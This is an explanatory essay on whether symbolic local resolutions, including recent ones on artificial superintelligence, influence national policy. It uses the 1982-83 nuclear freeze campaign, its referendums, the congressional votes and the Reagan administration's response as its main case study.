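# Do symbolic local resolutions on catastrophic technology risk change national policy?

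## What a symbolic local resolution is and how it might move a national government

A symbolic resolution is a formal statement by a public body that creates no legal duty. Town councils, town meetings, counties and state legislatures pass them, usually to ask a national government to do something they lack the power to do. Localities in the United States and elsewhere have passed them on nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops, climate change and, most recently, artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Organisers generally hope national policy will follow.

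New Jersey put a typical text to its voters on November 2, 1982. Public Question No. 1, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, asked whether they supported a "nuclear freeze", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop adding to their nuclear arsenals at the same time, and urged the federal government to pursue one. Washington was to propose that both countries immediately halt all further testing, production and deployment of warheads, missiles and delivery systems, and to apply the savings to "human needs and tax reduction". The drafting looks careful, since the call for a "mutual, verifiable" halt addresses the objections that America would disarm alone or that the Soviets would cheat, and the phrase about savings offers something to both the left and the right.

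The question's interpretive statement described the referendum as "non-binding". If the question passed, New Jersey's secretary of state had to send the result to the president, the Speaker of the House and the president of the Senate within twenty days of the election, but no one else had to act. It passed by about two to one, with 1,250,468 votes in favour, according to Rutgers' *Public Questions During the Kean Administration*.

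In June 1982 the New Jersey Election Law Enforcement Commission, the state's campaign-finance regulator, debated whether groups had to report money they spent on the freeze question. Its *Public Session Minutes* (1982) record the points that national security belongs constitutionally to the president and Congress, and that the vote resembled both a petition to the national government and an opinion poll. They also record a worry that the outcome could influence state policy on nuclear energy. The commission put off its decision to the next meeting.

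### Kinds of local statement

The most common form is the council resolution, which elected members pass among themselves. *Mutual Nuclear Arms Freeze* (1982), which the Jefferson Township Council in New Jersey adopted unanimously that May, follows the standard structure of "whereas" clauses that give the reasons and "resolved" clauses that make the demands. The council endorsed the freeze petition and went beyond it by asking for a moratorium on the research and use of nuclear weapons. It told its clerk to send certified copies to federal and state officials, the United Nations and the Russian Embassy, and it asked the governor and state legislators to back a similar resolution.

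In New England, voters can do the same thing in person at the annual town meeting. In Bennington, Vermont, five percent of voters can petition for an advisory vote, and under the Vermont Statutes' *Initiative; advisory votes* (2025) the petition must state that it is advisory only. At the same meetings, voters also make binding decisions, such as those on reserve funds or equipment. Vermont towns can generally choose which advisory questions to put to a vote. In January 2007, in *Clift v. City of South Burlington*, the state's supreme court held that a city could refuse to put a question about abortion law to its voters because the subject did not concern municipal business, though the city could have allowed the vote.

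An advisory referendum, such as New Jersey's freeze question, is a public vote whose result binds no one. In Massachusetts, Somerville's *Question 6*, also from November 1982, was less direct. It asked whether voters should "instruct" their state senator to support a resolution that would only request a freeze from the two superpowers.

State legislatures write to Congress directly in messages called memorials. In March 1982, Maine's legislature adopted one titled *Joint Resolution Memorializing Congress to Support a Mutual Freeze on Nuclear Weapons*.

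Unlike all of these, a binding measure is a local ordinance, moratorium or ballot measure with legal force. A text's form does not settle whether it is symbolic or binding. Michigan's voters enacted their freeze statement as a state law, the Michigan Legislature's *Mutual Nuclear Weapons Freeze* (1982), but its content is symbolic. It required only that two legislative officers mail a paragraph to the president, two cabinet secretaries and every member of Congress by the end of the year.

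Courts have disagreed about whether local governments should take positions on issues outside their authority. In *Farley v. Healey* (1967), San Francisco's registrar had refused to process a petition, with more than 21,000 signatures, for a ballot declaration calling for withdrawal from Vietnam. A majority of the California Supreme Court ordered the registrar to proceed, reasoning that one purpose of local government is to represent citizens before Congress on matters the locality cannot control. Justice Burke dissented, arguing that voters elect members of Congress to do that and that a city council that pronounces on a war expresses only its members' private opinions. New Jersey judges took a view closer to Burke's on county ballots in *Board of Freeholders v. Szaferman*, barring a county from asking its voters whether to advise the state legislature on car insurance.

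### What happens to the letter

Congress gives local resolutions little formal attention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Messages, Petitions, Communications, and Memorials to Congress* (2024), the Senate prints the full text of state memorials in the *Congressional Record* but does not appear to print messages from cities. The House prints only a title, and appears to file city messages as petitions. When Oregon's legislature withdrew all its past requests for a constitutional convention, the House recorded this in one sentence and referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the Congressional Record's *Memorials* (2023). Committees rarely take formal action on such items, but the items may prompt an oversight hearing or appear in a committee report, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service text with the same title as the 2024 one.

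State legislators often send memorials to Congress, though they seem to doubt that memorials have much effect. *The Effectiveness of Intergovernmental Lobbying Mechanisms in the American Federal System* (Gollob and Leckrone, 2012) reports that state legislatures sent 4,119 between 1987 and 2006. In its survey, legislators in five states rated five ways of influencing Washington from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective). Memorials came last at 1.9, while meeting the state's own members of Congress scored 3.8. The survey drew only 105 replies and measured belief, so it cannot show what memorials achieve. Still, about half of the respondents had introduced at least one memorial in a two-year session. One explained that memorials might shape the agenda if enough states sent the same message, and another said they worked better as part of a wider grass-roots effort.

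### Agenda-setting

Those legislators were describing what political scientists call agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials and the media attend to, rather than what officials decide about them. The usual starting point is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three more or less independent streams: problems come to notice, specialists refine proposals, and the political mood shifts with elections and campaigns. Large changes tend to happen when an advocate joins the three during a short window of opportunity. In this framework, a wave of local resolutions is mostly part of the political mood, though the freeze campaign also had a ready-made proposal.

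Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy stays the same for decades and then changes abruptly, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. Part of the answer, according to *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, is that "attention spans are limited in governments just as they are in people". A small circle of specialists and interest groups handles most issues, and pressure from one side brings out pressure from the other, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Occasionally positive feedback takes over, and leaders talk about an issue, the public worries more, and leaders then talk about it even more.

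They also stress that American politics offers many places to start. The national tobacco settlement grew out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied. This is encouraging for local campaigners, but the parallel is loose because an attorney general can sue a tobacco company, while a township has no power over missiles. Its resolution can work only through the attention it attracts.

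### How a resolution could matter

Residents of Newfane, Vermont, population 1,645, have argued more than most about whether local resolutions influence national policy. VTDigger's *To debate or not to debate on world issues* (2026) covered the dispute. Dan DeWalt, who has brought a string of advisory petitions, wrote that "When Vermont Town Meetings speak, the nation and the world listens." Another resident, Cristine White, doubted very much that anyone in Washington bases a decision on a Newfane vote. White is surely right about any single vote, but the case for resolutions rests on less direct effects.

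One way a local resolution might move a national government is through news coverage. A town that debates nuclear war along with its snowplow and school budget makes a good story, and the *New York Times* described it that way in 1982. Even Justice Burke, who thought such resolutions had no legal significance, conceded that they "make good news copy".

A local resolution may also influence national policy by showing legislators what their constituents think. A member of Congress may know the national polls well but have a poor sense of opinion in the home district. A referendum provides a count of actual votes, often broken down by county or ward. This can only change the behaviour of a legislator who had misjudged the voters and who cares what they think.

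A vote can also help politicians who already agree in private, even if it changes nobody's mind. They can point to the result at home when opponents call the position extreme.

A local resolution might also move a national government by spreading to other places. Jefferson Township attempted this by requesting a matching state resolution. In March 2006, four other Vermont communities backed DeWalt's article calling for the impeachment of President George W. Bush, and 38 more did so a year later.

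The last route is capacity-building, meaning what a campaign adds to a movement's members, skills, money, allies and organisations. Somebody has to collect the signatures, speak at the meeting and find out which neighbours will help. This can help the movement years later on a different issue, even if nobody in Washington notices the resolution. But a campaign also takes time that activists may need for other work. DeWalt filed no petition for 2026 because protests against President Trump were taking up the time.

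### How it could do nothing, or harm

Politicians can respond to a local resolution with only a statement of their own. Mayhew (1974), in *Congress*, called this position-taking, meaning a public statement or vote whose value to the politician lies in pleasing an audience, and described the politician as "a speaker rather than a doer". Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, quote Mayhew's later remark that politicians "often get rewarded for taking positions rather than achieving effects". A councillor who votes for a freeze can be rewarded without having to deliver one, and a senator can be rewarded in the same way for responding with a speech. A government can also defuse a movement by adopting its language or a weaker version of its demand, which is called co-optation.

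A local victory might also reduce demand for a national one. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) studied this possibility with city and state smoking laws. Local laws can make a state law more likely, because they show that the idea is popular and workable, and campaigners can build on them. The paper calls this the snowball effect. Local laws can also make a state law less likely, because the people who most wanted a law now have one where they live and may stop pushing. This is the pressure valve effect. Both effects can happen at once and cancel out, so a study that finds no average effect may have missed both.

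Shipan and Volden suggest in a footnote that a snowball effect is more likely where localities have limited jurisdiction, because a local win then looks incomplete. A town's resolution on nuclear weapons is the extreme case. It protects nobody in the town, so it can relieve pressure only by making activists feel they have done their part. The pressure valve effect is therefore a smaller worry for symbolic resolutions than for binding measures, though not a negligible one.

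Backlash, the opposition that a resolution provokes, is easier to see. White complained that Newfane approved millions of dollars of spending in under five minutes and then spent nearly three hours on Gaza. Burlington's council voted 7–5 in early 2026 against putting a pledge about Israel on the ballot, and its president argued that doing so would "deepen fractures in our community". Leaders in Montpelier considered giving the city council a veto over nonbinding petitions but dropped the idea when citizens objected.

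A higher government can preempt a lower one by removing its power to act on a subject. Preemption mainly threatens binding measures, because a symbolic resolution contains no rule to override. The nearest equivalent for such resolutions is a restriction on putting the question to voters, as in the New Jersey car insurance case.

### Four levels of effect, and the problem of cause

Arguments about whether a campaign "worked" often mix up quite different achievements. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, separates the question of why some problems reach government agendas from the question of why governments never adopt some of the policies that get there. It helps to split the matter further, into four levels. For the freeze they would look like this:

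1. Attention: newspapers cover the votes, and officials discuss them.
2. Official positions: candidates, members of Congress or the president endorse a freeze or change how they talk about arms control.
3. Adopted policy: the government changes a budget, a law or a negotiating offer.
4. Results in the world: the superpowers build fewer weapons, or the risk of war falls.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. DeWalt's impeachment articles drew national attention, but Bush served out his full term. Results can also occur without the policy; for example, a country may build fewer weapons because its rival has collapsed.

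The hard part at every level is knowing what would have happened without the resolutions. Towns pass resolutions where opinion has already moved, and that opinion also reaches Congress through polls, letters and elections. A legislator from a pro-freeze state who votes for a freeze might have voted the same way without the state's referendum.

Anyone who credits the referendums with changing national policy also has to separate their effect from that of other events. Campaigners marched in New York in June 1982, and New Jersey held its referendum on the same day as the midterm congressional elections. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops called for a halt to new nuclear weapons, and *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, reached a very large audience.

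Counting only the well-known cases also makes the estimated success rate far too high. People remember the freeze because it grew, but most of the 4,119 memorials are largely forgotten.

Some kinds of evidence handle these problems better than others. Public statements are weak evidence, since officials have reasons to deny that pressure moved them and campaigners have reasons to claim credit. Private papers are much better. A memo showing that a president's staff discussed the local votes and changed a plan because of them would be about as strong as evidence gets here, but a memo that merely mentions the votes shows only that the staff noticed them. Timing is more useful for ruling out an explanation than for proving one. If officials settled a policy before the first town voted, the votes cannot have influenced it.

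The remaining method is to compare legislators whose districts voted with similar legislators whose districts did not, or an issue that had resolutions with one that did not. The places that vote differ from the places that don't, which tends to exaggerate the effect. But if a vote in Vermont changes the headlines in Texas, comparing the two states will understate it. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* (Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner, 2011) found little evidence that shifts in state agendas move national attention over the short term, but it measured state agendas in the aggregate, which could easily hide the effect of one unusual campaign.

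## The nuclear freeze: from New England town meetings to a vote in Congress

The freeze that New Jersey's voters endorsed in 1982 was largely the idea of Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher who had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975. In 1979 several of those groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg urged a meeting of activists that December to ask both superpowers to stop instead. She told the activists that if they did this, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

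In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three peace organisations published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. In it she demanded that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand that New Jersey's ballot later repeated. Neither side would have to give up existing weapons at first, and reductions would follow the halt.

In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg called for a complete halt and argued that satellites and inspectors could check it more easily than a partial one. It would also preserve the rough parity between the two countries and block a new generation of "counterforce" weapons, which could destroy the other side's missiles before launch. A government that feared such an attack might fire its own missiles on a false warning.

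Specialists had doubts about both points. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for members of Congress, judged that the United States could monitor deployments and full missile tests fairly well but would struggle to monitor production. They added that a freeze would make existing imbalances more permanent. The United States had more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union had more launchers, greater total explosive power and a newer force, which would age more slowly. Forsberg's supporters thought these advantages roughly cancelled out, but the Reagan administration thought the balance favoured Moscow.

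Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace groups, then seek endorsements from major national organisations and persuade "Middle America", and only then take the issue into electoral politics. Randy Kehler, who became the campaign's first national coordinator, explained in an interview for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that organisers from earlier movements expected to "get creamed in Washington" if they arrived without broad local support.

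### Western Massachusetts, November 1980

Kehler was working at a community peace centre in western Massachusetts in autumn 1979 when he heard of the freeze through Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican. Hatfield had proposed a version as an amendment to SALT II, the arms control treaty then before the Senate, and people in Forsberg's circle had been discussing the idea with his advisers. The freeze had therefore reached the Senate before any town voted on it.

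Massachusetts lets citizens petition to put advisory questions on the ballot, and Kehler's group began collecting signatures in January 1980. Wittner writes that the movement's leaders were dismayed that enthusiasts had jumped ahead of the plan. By Kehler's dates, though, the petitioning started about three months before Forsberg published the *Call*, and the two efforts joined that spring. Kehler valued the ballot question mostly as a way to start conversations. People who might have refused to hear a lecture on missiles would listen to a neighbour talk about something they were going to vote on.

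The freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. According to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, it took 59 percent of the vote across the three state senate districts involved, less than the two-to-one margin Kehler later remembered.

On the same day, Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise to build up the military, and he carried much of the same area. Kehler, interviewed in Colrain, thought that both Reagan and the freeze had won there by close to two to one. Activists elsewhere could use this overlap to argue that Reagan's victory was no mandate for an arms race. The overlap is also a reason for caution, because people who voted for both may have seen no conflict between them, or may have cared much less about the freeze than about replacing Jimmy Carter.

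Kehler telephoned national news organisations until three in the morning after the election, but says that only *The Nation* and some peace and religious journals took up the story. Other organisers heard the news anyway, and *Time* dated the proposal's wide support from this vote. So the first local victories worked mainly by persuading other campaigners that the question could win. This snowball effect had not yet reached officials.

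Events outside the campaign also helped it grow. Reagan and members of his administration talked about limited nuclear war, and in autumn 1981 enormous crowds in Europe marched against new missiles there. Kehler repeated a joke of the time, "Every time Reagan opens his mouth, the freeze campaign doubles in size." The campaign might well have grown without western Massachusetts, but it already had a tested method when the public became alarmed.

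### Vermont and the 1982 referendums

On 2 March 1982, Vermonters voted on the freeze at their town meetings. Kehler says the national press began paying major attention to the campaign only then, and treated it as if it had come out of nowhere.

About 160 Vermont towns backed the freeze, though sources differ on the exact number. The Burlington Free Press (1982) reported 129 the next morning, evidently an early count. Wittner gives 159 out of 180. The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power* reports that the freeze passed in all but 32 of 192 towns, which makes 160. The Initiative and Referendum Institute's *Vermont* gives more than 160 out of over 200, but combines 1981 and 1982. The totals probably differ because some towns avoided a vote. Barton's residents decided 56–32 not to vote on it, Goshen's tabled it, and Barre Town's selectmen refused to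 allow a formal vote.

Some of these votes were tiny. Pittsfield backed the freeze 43–2 and Franklin rejected it 113–11, while the larger town of Colchester approved it 1,195–638. When the freeze came up in Benson the following year, a retired Army colonel objected that it had nothing to do with running the town, and the question was dropped on a point of order, according to The Burlington Free Press' *Voters Still Interested in Peace, Disarmament* (1983).

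That autumn campaigners put the freeze on ballots covering about a third of the national electorate, and Wittner calls this the largest referendum on a single issue in American history. Austin Ranney, a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, tabulated the statewide votes in an article now in the Reagan Presidential Library's folder of White House papers *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*. He listed freeze votes in nine states and the District of Columbia, with Arizona the only defeat. Campaigners and most later accounts say that the freeze won in nine states out of ten. The extra state is almost certainly Montana, where 57 percent voted against basing a new missile, the MX, in the state. Ranney listed that vote separately, with those on nuclear power and waste.

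Counts of the local votes also vary. Lowenthal and Freedman reported 25 wins on 28 state and local ballots in November, while Wittner counted 37 cities and counties voting in addition to the states and the District, with three losses among them. Despite these differences, all the counts show the freeze winning nearly everywhere.

Ranney's figures add up to about 9.9 million votes for the freeze and 7.0 million against, or 58 percent in favour. Support ranged widely, from 76 percent in Wisconsin, which voted in September, to only 52.5 percent in California. The polls of 1982 and 1983, as Wittner reports them, averaged about 72 percent in favour and 20 percent opposed. Leaving out people with no opinion, that is almost four to one, while the vote was closer to three to two. The places that voted were not a representative sample of the country, and in California the president himself campaigned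 against the measure. Still, support seems to have been weaker than the polls suggested once opponents had made their case.

Ranney also noted that the freeze did not produce the unusually high turnout that some people had predicted. Turnout on the freeze averaged 37.6 percent of the voting-age population, against 40.2 percent for all the referendums Ranney studied that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the freeze average includes Wisconsin's September vote (24.4 percent) and the District of Columbia (23.3 percent). Without those two, the average is 41 percent.

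Comparing questions on the same ballot is fairer, and it mostly supports Ranney. In Massachusetts, 1.79 million people voted on the freeze and 1.93 million on a law about bottle deposits. In North Dakota, more people voted on whether to outlaw blackjack than on the freeze. In Michigan, the freeze drew the same turnout as a question on utility regulation. Many people supported the freeze, but there is little sign that it brought them to the polls.

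The wording of some questions probably inflated the result too. In Weston, Massachusetts, the ballot asked whether voters agreed that nuclear war was "not a survivable means of settling international conflict" and therefore wanted a freeze. The first half of the question led voters who agreed with it towards supporting the second. Weston voted 3,542 to 1,143 in favour, with 610 blanks, according to *Massachusetts Election Statistics 1982*.

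A deeper problem is that voters give up nothing by voting yes on an advisory question. *When Votes Are Words Not Deeds*, a 1988 article on the freeze referendum by the economists Susan Feigenbaum, Lynn Karoly and David Levy, treats such voting as a form of expression. Because the vote will not bring about a freeze, someone can vote yes to express a hope or a fear without having weighed what a freeze would involve. A referendum is therefore a decent measure of what people want to say but a poorer measure of what they would give up for a freeze, which a legislator has more reason to care about.

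Councils and legislatures kept passing resolutions after the referendums. In the spring of 1982, *Time* had counted 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures with resolutions. Wittner reports that by November 1983 the campaign's own tally had reached more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and 23 state legislatures.

The last number includes legislatures in which only one house had acted. Ohio's state Senate passed a freeze resolution 19–14 in May 1983, after a Republican amendment to call for a "reduction" instead had failed 17–16. The preamble that the committee sent to the floor dealt as much with Ohio's economy as with missiles. It said that the state's cities were desperate for jobs and that military spending created fewer of them than civilian industry did.

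### From Vermont to the House floor

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution later in March 1982. Kehler and Forsberg had spoken with Kennedy by telephone shortly before, just after the burst of coverage from Vermont. The two organizers were thrilled, and "I mean who was going to say no" to two senators, Kehler asked later. But they also worried that the campaign was getting ahead of its strategy, which had put electoral politics last.

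This is the clearest case of the town votes affecting what national officials did, and the effect was mainly on timing. Hatfield had favoured a freeze since 1979, so the Vermont votes did not create his support, but they can help explain why he and Kennedy acted that month and why reporters came to the press conference. Lowenthal and Freedman, writing the same year, said that the initial impetus for the freeze bills in Congress came from the grass-roots movement. They added that Reagan had been slow to offer an arms control plan, which left a gap that freeze supporters filled.

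Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner soon offered a rival resolution, which called for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels". Kennedy and Hatfield believed the superpowers were already about even and could freeze at once. The Jackson-Warner resolution assumed the Soviets were ahead, so the Americans had to catch up or both countries had to cut before a freeze. Reagan endorsed it on 31 March. Lowenthal and Freedman observed that after this the two sides in the debate were arguing less about whether to have a freeze than about the order of events.

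That let members of Congress vote for something called a freeze while supporting the president's new weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text in June that praised Reagan's proposed talks and did not mention a freeze. The House Foreign Affairs Committee instead endorsed a real freeze, 28–8.

The House voted on 5 August 1982. Opponents moved to replace the committee's text with a substitute that put arms reductions ahead of a freeze, and won 204–202, according to *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* in Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Kehler was right that the campaign came within one vote of defeating the substitute, because a single switch would have produced a tie, and a tied amendment fails. The House then passed the altered resolution 273–125.

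Kehler was proud of the result because the campaign had barely begun to build a lobbying network. The administration was already trying to defeat the freeze, and a later section covers those efforts.

The November elections gave the Democrats 26 more seats in the House, and the freeze came back in March 1983. The most revealing vote came early in the debate. NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported that members refused, 226–195, to exempt the MX and other parts of Reagan's build-up from the freeze. The previous August, 202 members had stood by an immediate freeze, so its core support had grown by about 24 votes. The questions and attendance differed, but the increase is about the size of the Democratic gain. The referendums may have helped some of those Democrats win, but voters in a recession year also had many other reasons to vote against the president's party.

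The House debated the resolution for 42 hours over six days. Mackay (1983) reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, written for an Illinois magazine, that members could not agree on whether it would bind the president. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, said that embracing it was "like trying to embrace 50 pounds of jello". Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat who supported it, wanted his colleagues to stop fussing over the text and pass it, because it was "basically a message to the president".

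Supporters used the local votes as an argument. In a statement held by West Virginia University, one House member reminded colleagues that more than 30 percent of the electorate had been able to vote on a freeze in November, and that 60 percent of those voting had said yes. The statement does not show whether these figures persuaded anyone who was undecided.

On 4 May 1983 the House passed the resolution 278–149. By then opponents had added several conditions to it, which are summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. Either country could replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. The resolution would not stop the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons before both governments had ratified an agreement. The freeze would lapse if negotiated reductions did not follow within a reasonable period.

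Republicans said they had gutted the resolution, while Kehler thought the freeze was "basically intact". Kehler has a point about the goal, since the text still called for an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze. But the conditions let a member vote for it without opposing any weapon in the meantime. This probably explains some of the difference between 226 votes in March and 278 in May.

The Republican-controlled Senate never passed the freeze. Kennedy offered it as an amendment to other legislation in October 1983 and again a year later, and both times the Senate voted to table it, which kills a proposal without a direct vote on its merits.

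### The MX missile

The MX was a large new land-based missile, central to Reagan's build-up. Votes on it are a better test than the vote on the freeze resolution because they determined whether Congress would fund a weapon that a freeze would have stopped.

On 24 May 1983, twenty days after passing the freeze, the House voted 239–186 to release money for the MX missile, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. At least 82 members must have voted for both. The freeze received 278 votes in a House of 435 seats, so at most 157 of the votes for the MX could have come from members who had not backed the freeze. The real number who voted for both was probably higher than 82, since some opponents of the freeze must have been absent or voted against the MX.

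Activists called these members "freeze phonies". Strictly speaking, the members had not contradicted themselves, because the freeze was to be mutual and the Soviets had not agreed to it. Kehler guessed that fewer than a hundred of the freeze's supporters in the House, and perhaps only fifty, thought it a good idea. He believed the others voted for it because their constituents were pressing them and they expected it never to happen. This is position-taking in Mayhew's sense. His guess seems too low, given that 186 members were willing to vote against the missile, but he had reason to exaggerate the movement's support.

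Five months earlier, on 7 December 1982, the House had voted the other way, removing all $988 million for building the MX that year. This was a month after the referendums, and the Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* reported that members of Congress felt strongly that voters had turned from hawks to doves. Geraldine Ferraro, a New York Democrat who had twice voted for the missile, switched, explaining, "I'm very much for the nuclear freeze". The vote was 245–176, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 751*; the newspaper wrongly gave it as 276–145.

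This looks like the strongest evidence that the freeze votes affected policy, but the dispute over where to base the missiles is a good rival explanation. The administration wanted to put them close together in Wyoming, a plan known as "dense pack", which members of both parties thought foolish. Some compared it with the aircraft lined up at Pearl Harbor. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee had already voted 9–0 to withhold money for manufacturing the MX until the administration settled on a suitable place for it, and a unanimous vote cannot have come from freeze supporters alone. By May 1983 the administration had dropped dense pack, and Congress approved the money. Ferraro's switch suggests that the freeze changed some votes, though the basing plan probably changed more.

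| Date | What the chamber did | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House replaces the immediate freeze with one that follows reductions | 204–202 | Voteview |
| 7 December 1982 | House removes money for building the MX | 245–176 | Voteview |
| 4 May 1983 | House passes the amended freeze | 278–149 | Voteview |
| 24 May 1983 | House releases money for the MX | 239–186 | Voteview |
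| July 1983 | House refuses to cut $2.6 billion for the first 27 missiles | 220–207 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate tables the freeze | 58–40 | Voteview |
| 1 November 1983 | House refuses to cut $2.2 billion for the MX | 217–208 | Voteview |
| 5 October 1984 | Senate tables the freeze again | 55–42 | Voteview |

The House margin for the MX missile fell from 53 votes in May 1983 to 13 in July and 9 in November, even though, by Wittner's account, the press was losing interest in the freeze that year. Local freeze groups were still lobbying and may deserve some of the credit for the narrowing margin, but they never won a vote that stopped the missile for good during this period.

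### Did the resolutions tell Congress anything new?

Members of Congress had other sources of information about public opinion, and other reasons to vote as they did. In a 1985 study of the congressional freeze votes, James McCormick found that a member's ideology and record of supporting the president best predicted how they voted. Illinois fits this pattern. Mackay reports that the state's members split by party in May 1983, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against. The one clear exception was William Lipinski, a Chicago Democrat who voted against the freeze even though his city had held a referendum on it.

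Marvin Overby's 1991 study of the freeze votes examined whether district opinion was linked to the roll calls. Such a link would not settle whether the freeze referendums mattered, because district opinion reaches Congress even without referendums.

Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, studied a case in which Congress followed the public in the opposite direction, asking how far public opinion drove the jump in military spending in Reagan's first year. He used three House votes on the defence budget from late 1981 to estimate how much money each of 108 representatives wanted to spend. He measured opinion in their districts with a 1980 election survey that asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from greatly decreasing defence spending to greatly increasing it. He also allowed for the member's party, Reagan's popularity in the district,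 and what each state paid in taxes and received from the Pentagon.

For each point a district leaned further towards higher spending, its representative wanted almost $13 billion more. The public as a whole was about 1.2 points above neutral, so the effect of public opinion was roughly $16 billion, nearly all of that year's increase after inflation. Members in the safest seats responded to district opinion about as strongly as members who had barely won.

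The exact figure of $13 billion deserves little weight, because the survey reached only about 19 people per district and the margin of error runs from under $2 billion to about $24 billion. Bartels also concedes that members and voters may have been reacting separately to the same events, including the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even so, members of Congress learned through ordinary channels, without a wave of town resolutions, that the public wanted more defence spending in 1980, and many of them seem to have acted on it.

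Bartels notes that much of the enthusiasm for higher military spending had gone by late 1981. This was before Vermont voted. A public belief that the build-up had gone far enough may therefore have led to the town meetings, the referendums and the growing doubts about the MX in Congress.

The referendums added little information about public opinion. Six polls in 1982 had already shown large majorities for a freeze, and the ballots, if anything, showed that it was less popular than the polls implied. But the referendums did give some members of Congress a count from their own districts. They also let the campaign show that it had people there willing to collect signatures, whereas people who favor a freeze in a poll may never write a letter or visit their representative's office. Wittner says that the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts by mid-1982.

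The votes did more to attract attention than to inform. Around 180 Vermont towns debated nuclear war on a single Tuesday, which gave reporters a fixed date and scenes to describe, as polls did not. Kennedy and Hatfield held their press conference within weeks, and five months later the House voted on a proposal that Kehler could not get into a newspaper in November 1980.

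## The nuclear freeze: what the Reagan administration did in response

While Congress argued over the freeze, the White House campaigned against it. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, later recalled that officials widely saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser in 1982, told Wittner in a 1999 interview that officials had feared losing support in Congress for new nuclear weapons and had seen the freeze as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election in 1984.

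Former officials may exaggerate the strength of an opponent they went on to beat, but the papers they wrote in 1982 support these memories. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, by Maar, quotes several from the Reagan Library. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in April 1982 that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. On 16 April Red Cavaney, of the White House Office of Public Liaison, warned that the freeze would probably push every subject except jobs out of public debate. He doubted that officials could neutralise the movement and wanted them to reduce its influence instead, without mocking people whose beliefs might have moral roots.

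In these papers, senior officials paid some attention to small towns, but they wrote more about churches, and about the demonstrations they expected that summer, than about any town's vote. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, quotes a letter of 30 April to Edwin Meese, Reagan's counsellor, from John Kwapisz, a lawyer who knew field organising. Kwapisz wrote that Congress alone no longer settled policy and that "the focus is shifting to local communities, to the grass roots". A week earlier, Clark had urged colleagues not to make enemies of the people raising the alarm, and named the evangelist Billy Graham, forty Catholic bishops and "the Mayor of Pella, Iowa".

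### The counter-campaign

After Kennedy and Hatfield announced their freeze resolution in March 1982, officials met to plan what McFarlane called "a huge effort" against it. McFarlane chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency, and told its members and their deputies to travel the country and speak against the freeze. In *The SDI*, Santese (2023) draws on the group's records, gives its official name as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, and describes Clark as the main force behind it.

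The group wanted to stop worried people from becoming activists. In his memo of 22 April, Clark proposed persuading them that the administration's policies would "best meet their desire that the United States do something" about the danger of nuclear war. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, wrote that officials had to adopt the "freeze language" or they would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement".

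The administration responded directly to the referendums. Santese finds that after the House vote of August 1982 the group turned to the states about to vote. In Wisconsin, Elizabeth Dole, who ran the Office of Public Liaison, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort". Staff lobbied the governor and the other main candidates by telephone and letter, sent senior speakers and placed newspaper articles. Maar writes that the administration worked with an anti-freeze coalition in every state with a referendum. It publicly denied that the government was campaigning against the referendums.

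The administration's response is the clearest sign that local votes got the White House's attention. None of the referendums could bind the president, yet his staff spent months trying to defeat them, and he campaigned against the Californian one himself. They mostly failed, since Arizona was the only state to reject the freeze. Peterson thinks the effort was muddled for most of 1982. In Oklahoma City on 16 March, Reagan said a freeze did not go far enough, because he wanted reductions. Two weeks later he said it would lock in a Soviet "margin of superiority". The coordinated plan Clark had asked for was still not working properly by the November elections.

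After those elections, in which Republicans lost seven percent of the Catholic vote compared with 1980, some staff looked for a way to split the movement. A December 1982 memo suggested pushing abortion, on which the Catholic bishops agreed with Reagan, to draw attention away from the freeze, on which they disagreed with him. Cavaney had also counted on evangelical Christians to support the president almost unanimously, but polling showed that they favoured a freeze by about three to one, much like other Americans.

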